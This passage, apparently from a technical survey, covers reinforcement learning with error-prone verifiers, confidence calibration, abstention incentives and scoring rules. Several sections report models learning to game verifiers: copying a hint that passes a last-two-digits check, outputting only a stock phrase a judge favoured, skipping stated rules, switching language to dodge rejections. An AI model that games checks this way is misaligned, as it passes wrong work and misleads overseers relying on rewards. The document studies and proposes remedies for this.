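
A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a Youden's index of J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Because the reward is either 1 or 0, J equals the average reward for a correct answer minus the average reward for a wrong one.

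Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with an error-prone verifier. They treat each prompt as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of a gambler choosing between slot machines, in which each "arm" is one way of tackling the problem. In the simplest case there is one right way and one wrong way. If p is the probability that the model takes the wrong way, it changes at the rate

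dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Since η, σ and the last factor are positive, the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. Noise that leaves J positive affects only the speed, and at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as long.

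If a model is right half the time, the verifier with J = 0.7, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, accepts 55% of all answers, so σ is √(0.55 × 0.45) = 0.497. The average advantage is (0.9 − 0.55) / 0.497 = +0.70 for a correct answer and −0.70 for a wrong one. A perfect verifier would give +1 and −1, so training with this one still makes correct answers more common, but more slowly. A verifier that accepts 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones also accepts 55% overall, but its J is −0.1. Correct answers then get an average advantage of −0.10, so each round of training makes them slightly rarer.

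To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the unit-test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
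| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, and the equation suggests why. The model is wrong on most attempts at first, so a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards far more wrong answers than correct ones. For a model that is right 12.8% of the time, the difference in average advantage between correct and wrong answers (J/σ) is 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives and only 0.68 if they are all false positives.

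These runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. The theory predicts that with a drift penalty they never would, because the reward and the penalty balance at an accuracy that depends on J and is lower for a noisier verifier.

Models also differ in how much reward noise they can be trained with. Gupta and Joshi report experiments by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards on a share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

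### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the two error rates, simple arithmetic can undo random errors on average. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do it. Their backward correction replaces the reward with

(reward − false positive rate) / J.

If a verifier has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, then J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The corrected reward is 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct answers are accepted 80% of the time and wrong answers 10% of the time, so their average rewards are 1 and 0, the same as with a perfect verifier. The correction's weakness is that dividing by J amplifies noise when J is small.

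The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, here 0.2. It multiplies the update from each accepted answer by 0.2 and from each rejected answer by 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong answers. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers without directly changing that of correct ones, which gain the probability the wrong ones lose.

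GRPO's normalisation would cancel both corrections, because it removes any shift or rescaling of a reward with two values. Cai and colleagues therefore skip it in the corrected runs, so those runs differ from ordinary GRPO in normalisation as well as in the correction. Some of the benefit may come from the change in normalisation, since random errors with a positive J leave the expected gradient in the right direction even without a correction.

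In simulations with the error rates above, both corrections brought most models close to the accuracy they reached with clean rewards. For real errors, Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker and sent a random tenth of its rejections to TinyV, a small language model used as a second verifier. These "appeals" restore some of the rewards lost to wrong rejections and give a running estimate of the false negative rate. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks.

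| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The judge did worse than the checker every time and left the Llama model less accurate than before training.

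Cai and colleagues also tested verifier errors that depend on how an answer is written. Their simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% of those in unusual formats, such as decimals. J is 0.75 for standard formats and 0.35 for unusual ones, so according to the bandit analysis the model should still have learned. But uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the forward correction instead raised it to 31.9%.

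The corrections have limits too. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed when the answer keys contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when the correction used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that the model can learn to trigger.

### A verifier that checks only the last two digits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task in which a model can learn to pass the verifier with wrong answers. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and six digits to apply it to. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 22, then 121121 becomes 122212122212. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. The prompt also includes a twelve-digit hint that has the correct last two digits but contains errors earlier.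 A model that copies the hint therefore passes without applying the rule.

Moya and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on demonstrations, of which 30% solved the task, 30% copied the hint and 40% got the last digit wrong. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses per round and no drift penalty. The table gives average results on new prompts over five runs of each kind of training.

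| | Accepted | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| After GRPO with all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| After GRPO with a quarter of them audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Ordinary GRPO produced an almost perfect reward and almost no correct answers, even though J was positive at the start. The verifier initially accepted every correct answer and 56% of the wrong ones, which gives J = 0.44. By the end, it accepted 99% of the wrong answers and J had fallen to about 0.01. The verifier had not changed, but the model was giving a different kind of wrong answer. J therefore depends on the model as well as the verifier, and a value measured before training can be badly out of date by the end.

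The reward alone does not explain why correctness fell, because a copied hint earns no more than a correct answer. Rad and colleagues show that when several approaches earn the reward, GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever was most common at the start. Copying was initially more common than answering correctly (39.1% against 30.5%), so this may be part of the explanation. Moya and colleagues identify two effects that can increase the share of false passes. First, as copies make up more of the accepted answers, they have more influence on each update. Second, a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour copying even more, since the same parameters produce correct, rejected and copied answers.

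In the simpler simulations, whether correctness rose or fell depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

They also prove that false passes, the wrong answers a verifier accepts, cannot be detected from the training record. The verifier's verdicts, and therefore the rewards, gradients and probabilities, would be the same if every accepted answer were correct, so some accepted answers must be checked by other means. Their correction uses these audits to estimate which change to the model would make false passes more common. It then removes the part of that change that affects overall acceptance and moves the model in the opposite direction. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run. A version without the removal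 step reached about the same accuracy, but more slowly.

The shortcut was in the prompt and the demonstrations, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a model would find one by itself.

### Shortcuts nobody demonstrated

How readily a model learns a shortcut depends partly on how often it produces the shortcut by chance. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any answer containing a chosen trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When it was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model never adopted a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the extra reward it earned over answers without it.

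Verifiers that nobody had tampered with have failed in the same way. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase, and 94% of the outputs from a policy trained against it consisted only of "Thought Process:". Some logic puzzles require a model to infer the rule that sorts examples into two classes, but the verifier checks only the labels the model gives those examples. Models trained with this check often list the labels without stating a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Models also learn to avoid false negatives. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

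An incomplete verifier doesn't always lead to gaming. Weak unit tests for a set of basic Python problems inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. The wrong solutions that passed were apparently scattered mistakes, with no general trick for the model to learn.

### Gains from random rewards

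Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from Alibaba's Qwen family. This is a problem because some Qwen models improve even when the reward contains no information. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. A random reward has J = 0, so the bandit analysis predicts no systematic change. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

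*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model. It attributes the contrast to contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The starting scores were also probably too low, because Qwen's base models do much worse with the official chat format than without it. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model getting used to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on the contamination explanation and suggests that random or wrong rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

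Other explanations focus on the training algorithm. Shao and colleagues thought that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one update, amplified Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability across outputs. It also says that the data it used for training did not overlap with Qwen's, although that would not rule out contaminated test problems.

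The effect may not be limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an OLMo-2 model whose prompts contained strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included a mathematics instruction, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. On this account, the prompt brings out an ability the model already has, and some random updates happen to reinforce it.

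This affects the experiments above to different degrees. Rad and colleagues in effect ran the control, since their verifier with J = 0 is a random reward, and it raised the success rate by only 0.6 points. Moya and colleagues invented their task, so memorised answers are very unlikely to explain their result. Cai and colleagues' figures are more likely to be affected, because two of their four models belong to the Qwen2.5-Math family and their benchmarks include MATH-500. Their Llama model also improved on the plain checker, but by only 1.4 points, with reported uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.9 on the two scores. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies include a run with random rewards, test more than one family of models, and use benchmarks published after the model's training data was collected.

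## What a correctness reward leaves out: confidence, abstention and manner

Even a perfect verifier checks only whether the answer is right. The reward doesn't depend on how sure the model sounds, whether it should have answered at all, or whether anyone could follow its reasoning, unless one of these changes the answer.

### Two routes to overconfidence

A correctness reward distorts the probability with which a model gives its answer, and it ignores any confidence that the model states in words.

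In the bridge example, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This is a straight line that rises with q, so the best policy answers A every time. A model that answers A 70% of the time, in line with the evidence, is right in 58% of cases, and one that always answers A is right in 70%. Training therefore improves accuracy by 12 points and ruins the calibration of the answer probabilities, since the model now gives A a probability of 1. It would do the same if A had a 55% or a 95% chance of being right, so the probabilities no longer separate shaky answers from safe ones. (The 0.7 describes many questions that look alike to the model. If the model sees one question often enough in training, it can simply memorise the answer.)

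A drift penalty weakens this effect. If the model starts at q = 0.7, the best policy has q = 0.78 at β = 1 and q = 0.992 at β = 0.1.

Supervised training on the right answers has a different optimum. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which averages

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

and is lowest at q = 0.7. Raising q to 0.99 increases the loss from 0.61 to 1.39, because the cases in which B is right become very expensive. Under a correctness reward, a wrong answer costs the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

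A confidence stated in words, by contrast, does not affect the reward. Answer A earns 0.7 on average whatever confidence figure follows it, so the derivative of the expected reward with respect to that figure is zero.

GRPO does not, on average, reinforce high confidence if the model states its confidence after its answer. Every token of a correct answer gets a positive advantage, including the tokens that state the confidence, but high and low figures that follow the same answer get the same advantage. Raising the probability of one figure lowers the probability of the others, so the updates cancel on average. The figure can still drift by chance, or because training changes parameters that also affect it. If the model states its confidence before it answers, the updates no longer cancel, and training favours whichever opening tends to precede correct answers, even if the figure in it is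 wrong.

The reward therefore can't correct a model's initial confidence, which is usually too high. Wang and colleagues found that some models hardly ever state a confidence below 0.5. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which reasoning models stayed highly confident when they were wrong, and sometimes became more confident as their reasoning got longer.

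### Supervised training and RLVR on the same decisions

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared supervised training with GRPO on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and on content moderation, in which the model labels a message safe or unsafe. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples of each task. The supervised models gave the label directly, while the GRPO models reasoned first. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the decision token, such as "B" or "Unsafe". The table gives accuracy and ECE for the smallest and the largest model, and its last row shows a remedy they propose.

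| Training | Knowledge, 1.7B | Knowledge, 8B | Moderation, 1.7B | Moderation, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5%, 0.299 | 80.5%, 0.168 | 82.2%, 0.162 | 81.8%, 0.173 |
| Supervised | 68.6%, 0.074 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.7%, 0.035 | 88.1%, 0.039 |
| GRPO | 73.7%, 0.244 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 87.8%, 0.122 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| GRPO with remedy | 73.7%, 0.160 | 82.4%, 0.106 | 88.6%, 0.087 | 88.5%, 0.071 |

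GRPO gave the highest accuracy in most comparisons with supervised training, but supervised training gave a much lower ECE. GRPO still reduced ECE from its starting level in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, mainly because the models got more answers right. On the knowledge questions, the smallest model's average confidence was about 97% before GRPO and 98% after. Here RLVR failed to correct existing overconfidence, which had almost no room to increase.

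The comparison also changes both the training signal and whether the model reasons before deciding, so the reward may not account for the whole difference in ECE. For both kinds of training, Yaldiz and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on the test set, which inflates the accuracy figures.

Their next experiments suggest that reasoning is a large part of the problem. They sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, and in 95–99.9% of them the decision token had a probability above 0.99. GRPO therefore had almost no cautious decisions to reinforce. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different label on another question. The decision switched to the new label in 92–100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token apparently reflects the conclusion of the reasoning and contains little information about whether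 it is sound.

A model can therefore have two quite different probabilities for the same answer. In the bridge example, q is the share of samples that answer A. A model that reasons first might reach A in 70% of its samples, yet give the final token a probability of 0.99 every time. The expected-reward argument applies to q, but Yaldiz and colleagues measured the probability of the final token. They expect RLVR to raise that probability even in a model that starts out calibrated, because each rewarded response reinforces its own decision, but they did not test this.

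Their remedy takes the decision token out of the GRPO update and trains it with a separate loss. If the decision was correct, the target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option. If it was wrong, the target is an equal probability for every option. A lower target could make the final token contradict the reasoning before it. The remedy reduced ECE in all twelve comparisons with GRPO. Accuracy stayed close to GRPO's, dropping by at most 2.7 points.

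The target is still too high, however. When a decision is right with probability p and there are K options, the loss is lowest at a confidence of

p + (1 − p)/K.

For p = 0.7, this is 0.85 with two options and 0.76 with five, so a model that fitted the loss perfectly would still be overconfident, most of all on yes-or-no decisions.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages a model from abstaining when it lacks the answer. A correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, so a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 on average.

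They prove this for any beliefs the model may have about the answer. Abstentions score zero by assumption. Every possible answer key accepts at least one response that isn't an abstention, and the number of plausible responses is finite, so at least one of them has a positive probability of being accepted and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining.

The assumption about the answer key excludes questions with no correct answer. If a problem lacks necessary information and the key accepts no response, guessing and abstaining both score zero. The assumption about grading fits most benchmarks well. Of the ten popular evaluations that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and one, WildBench, gave a little.

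The proof concerns a test-taker that maximises its score, but a benchmark doesn't train a model by itself. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate*, its post about the research, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, or confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues claim that developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores, and so select for guessing. With RLVR the link is direct, because the grader's verdict is the reward.

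Even so, a correctness reward discourages abstention more on some questions than on others. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, abstaining four times and guessing four times, and each guess has a 5% chance of being right. In 81% of such groups every guess fails, all eight rewards are zero, and GRPO changes nothing. If one guess succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while the abstentions and wrong guesses each get −0.38. The reward therefore seldom acts directly on questions the model can't answer, where abstaining matters most. Abstention on those questions is more likely to disappear indirectly, because the model learns from easier questions to always answer.

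The pressure to guess starts in pretraining, before any reward is applied. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), shows that a model trained to imitate text can be expected to invent facts even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach it to abstain on these, but a correctness reward gives no credit for abstaining.

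The traditional remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, answering pays when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L).

A model that is 70% sure should answer when the penalty for an error, L, is 1, because the expected reward for answering is 0.4. It should abstain when L = 3, because the expected reward falls to −0.2. Giving partial credit of L / (1 + L) for abstaining, and zero for errors, has the same effect. The two schemes produce identical advantages after GRPO's normalisation.

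Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty for errors, so that a model can guess when there is none and abstain when it is high. They tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows results for prompts that didn't mention the scoring, as percentages of all questions. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from rounded scores.

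| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed from a third to at least two thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it every time. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the check improved all four models' scores. With no penalty, it also improved accuracy slightly, but Kalai and colleagues had changed the method for that case so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

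This experiment supports the claim about incentives, since grading by accuracy penalises a useful safeguard. It can't show that such grading made the models hallucinate, because nobody trained a model under two grading schemes and compared the results. Kalai and colleagues also point out that real users rarely state a penalty, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves out answers like "probably A".

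### What happens to refusals

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained models with a correctness reward and measured how often they refused to answer. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition mathematics problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. They then trained four models on ordinary problems, telling them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. This training reduced refusals on unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases, and afterwards the models almost never refused.

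In a second version, unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the training set. A refusal earned a reward of 1 on these problems and 0 on the ordinary ones. The table compares the two versions, with plain training first in each cell.

| Model | Refusals on unanswerable mathematics | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
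| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

The remedy worked for the three larger models, and it carried over to unanswerable factual questions, 70–99% of which they refused. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse mathematics problems. Song and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal. That description fits MATH-500 better than AMC 2023, where accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points, although the AMC results cover only 40 problems, averaged over eight runs. Some of the loss may come from refusing solvable problems. In a manual check of 300 rewritten problems, about 13% of o3-mini's rewrites were faulty, so the training sometimes rewarded unjustified refusals.

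This reward teaches a model to recognize unanswerable questions, but not to recognize when its own answer is likely to be wrong. Suppose the model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and would solve it with probability s if it were answerable. The expected reward is u for refusing and (1 − u)s for answering. If the model is certain the problem is answerable, u is zero, and guessing has the higher expected reward even when s is only 5%. Abstaining on such problems is worthwhile only if it is rewarded more than a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

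Tu and colleagues include RLVR's effect on abstention in what they call the "RLVR tax", the side effects that come with higher benchmark scores. They warn that a model can raise its score just by attempting more questions. Suppose it answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. If it then attempts the other 500 and gets 50 right, its overall accuracy rises from 20% to 25%, but the share of its answers that are correct falls from 40% to 25%. To control for this, they compare accuracy on questions that all the compared models attempted, and measure ECE on the same questions using stated confidence.

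| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, supervised on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, supervised on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
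| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The 14B and 32B rows suggest that the correctness reward is not the only cause. Supervised training on reasoning examples, which uses no reward, removed almost all the abstentions. The models trained with reinforcement learning abstained about as rarely and had a slightly lower ECE. Supervised training probably has this effect because the examples nearly always end in an answer, and the model learns to imitate them.

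DeepSeek-R1 also abstained far less than DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate on the shared questions and its ECE was much lower, so a model can abstain less and still be better calibrated. R1's training included supervised examples and preference rewards as well as RLVR, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the correctness reward either. Song and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that RLVR itself removes refusals, because they measured the same models before and after RLVR.

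### Readability, length and instructions

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the classic example of a model that reasons well but writes badly. Its working was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The accuracy reward did not encourage clearer writing, because the verifier checked only the final answer, so a correct answer earned the same reward however the working was written.

The model's reasoning can also be wrong without lowering its reward. Tu and colleagues cite research in which models repeated flawed steps, or reasoned towards one conclusion but gave another as their answer, even as accuracy rose.

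Tu and colleagues' measurements on six mathematics benchmarks show that whether RLVR makes models verbose depends on the starting model and the training recipe. The table gives the median number of tokens per problem, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Starting model | Tokens | After reinforcement learning | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 924 | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 4,601 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,018 | Oat-Zero | 889 |
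| MiMo-7B-Base | 14,965 | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 11,982 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11,394 | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 6,330 |

A correctness reward favours length only as far as length helps. Outputs grow if more working leads to more correct answers, and shrink if long outputs hit a limit before reaching an answer. The training algorithm can add its own length bias. In its original form, GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much as it would be in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Per token, GRPO therefore penalises long wrong answers less than short ones and reinforces short correct answers more than long ones.

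The evidence on following instructions is mixed too. Several studies that Tu and colleagues cite found that models trained for long reasoning became worse at following instructions, especially in long outputs. Other studies trained models on instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. IFBench tests models on 58 kinds of constraint that are absent from the training data. Models often did poorly on it because they had overfitted to a few familiar constraints, but RLVR aimed at following instructions improved their results. Developers can therefore use a correctness reward to train the parts of a model's manner that a program can check, but checks for clarity or tact are much harder to write.

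### Whether the uncertainty survives inside the model

RLVR may damage a model's stated confidence more than its internal information about whether its answers are correct. If so, a developer could recover that information with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that activations contain such information. That work came before RLVR was common, so it doesn't show how much of the information remains after RLVR training.

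The consistency check on SimpleQA offers newer, indirect support. It removed about 68% of GPT-5's wrong answers and only 14% of its right ones. GPT-5's samples therefore disagreed much more often when its answer was wrong, even though it had answered almost every question. But the check depends on variety between samples, which a correctness reward reduces. Two samples from a model that answers A with probability 0.7 disagree 42% of the time. If training raises that probability to 0.99, they disagree 2% of the time, so the check catches far fewer errors even if A is still wrong three times in ten.

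After training their GRPO models, Yaldiz and colleagues tried to correct the models' confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a rule for converting stated probabilities into more accurate ones while preserving their order. When they fitted it on part of the moderation data, ECE on the rest fell from 0.107–0.122 to 0.041–0.049. But a model that always states its base rate also has a low ECE, and they did not report AUROC, which would have measured whether the models gave higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

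The conversion rule also carried over unevenly to a second moderation dataset. ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.016 for the 8B model, but only from 0.122 to 0.110 for the 4B model. A probe could also carry over unevenly, since it too needs examples with known answers and may be used on questions unlike them. To find out whether RLVR harms the knowledge or only its expression, researchers would have to fit probes to the same model before and after training and compare how well the probes separate right answers from wrong ones on new questions.

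## Calibrated probability as a reward

A calibration reward scores a model's stated probability against the actual outcome. Unlike a correctness reward, it changes when the stated probability goes from 70% to 99%. The choice of formula matters because several that look reasonable give the highest average reward to claims of certainty.

### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of c. The Brier score is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so its expected value is

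p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on c, and (c − p)² is smallest when c = p. The best policy therefore outputs the true probability.

The log loss is −log c if the answer is right and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong. The derivative of its expected value with respect to c is

(c − p) / (c(1 − c)),

which is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above it. The expected log loss is therefore also lowest at c = p. To turn either loss into a reward, one reverses its sign.

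Absolute error does not reward calibrated confidence. The loss is 1 − c if the answer is right and c if it is wrong, so its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)c. This is linear in c, so whenever p is above one half, the expected loss is lowest at c = 1. The table gives the expected losses for the bridge example, where p = 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Absolute error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
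| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

A model trained on absolute error would claim certainty about every answer more likely right than wrong. PPO-C's linear adjustment has the same fault.

### Why a proper score asks for more than calibration

Even with the best possible confidence, the expected Brier score in the bridge example is 0.21, because the model doesn't know enough to do better. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 separates this kind of ignorance from poor calibration. Put all answers with the same stated confidence into one group. If group k has confidence c_k and accuracy a_k, and overall accuracy is a, then

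Brier score = average of (c_k − a_k)² − average of (a_k − a)² + a(1 − a),

where the averages weight each group by its size. The first term is the calibration error. The second, which forecasters call resolution, measures how well the confidences sort the answers into more and less reliable groups, and it lowers the score. The third depends only on overall accuracy. Here are the four invented models from the start, which had ten answers each.

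| Confidence stated | Calibration error | Resolution | a(1 − a) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five answers, 0.6 on five | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 on the same two groups | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 on every answer (90% correct) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The second and third models are both perfectly calibrated, so the whole gap between their Brier scores comes from resolution. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on forecasting theory, gives the example of two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One always says 50%, and the other says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days. Both are calibrated, but the second is far more useful. The paper also cites a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra, which shows that a forecaster can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run whatever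 the weather. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about rain.

The drawback of a combined score is that a model can trade one part for another. The overconfident first model beats the perfectly calibrated third because its resolution of 0.04 outweighs its calibration error of 0.025. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports calibration separately from proper scores because a weather forecast can score well by becoming more informative even as its calibration worsens. A developer who trains on the Brier score should also measure ECE.

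### Bounded and unbounded scores

The Brier score of a single answer can't exceed 1, while the log loss has no upper limit. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.81 and a log loss of 2.30. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the Brier score only slightly, to 0.998, but triples the log loss to 6.91.

The Brier score and the log loss also differ in how they treat small errors near certainty. If the true probability is 0.5 and the model states 0.509, the expected Brier score is 0.000081 above its minimum. If the true probability is 0.99 and the model states 0.999, the excess is the same. The excess log loss is 0.00016 in the first case and 0.014 in the second, 87 times as much. The log loss therefore suits tasks in which the model must distinguish a one-in-a-hundred risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. But a single confident mistake can dominate a training update,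 and the penalty is infinite if the model states a probability of exactly 0 or 1 and is wrong. Developers usually clip the probabilities to keep the penalty finite.

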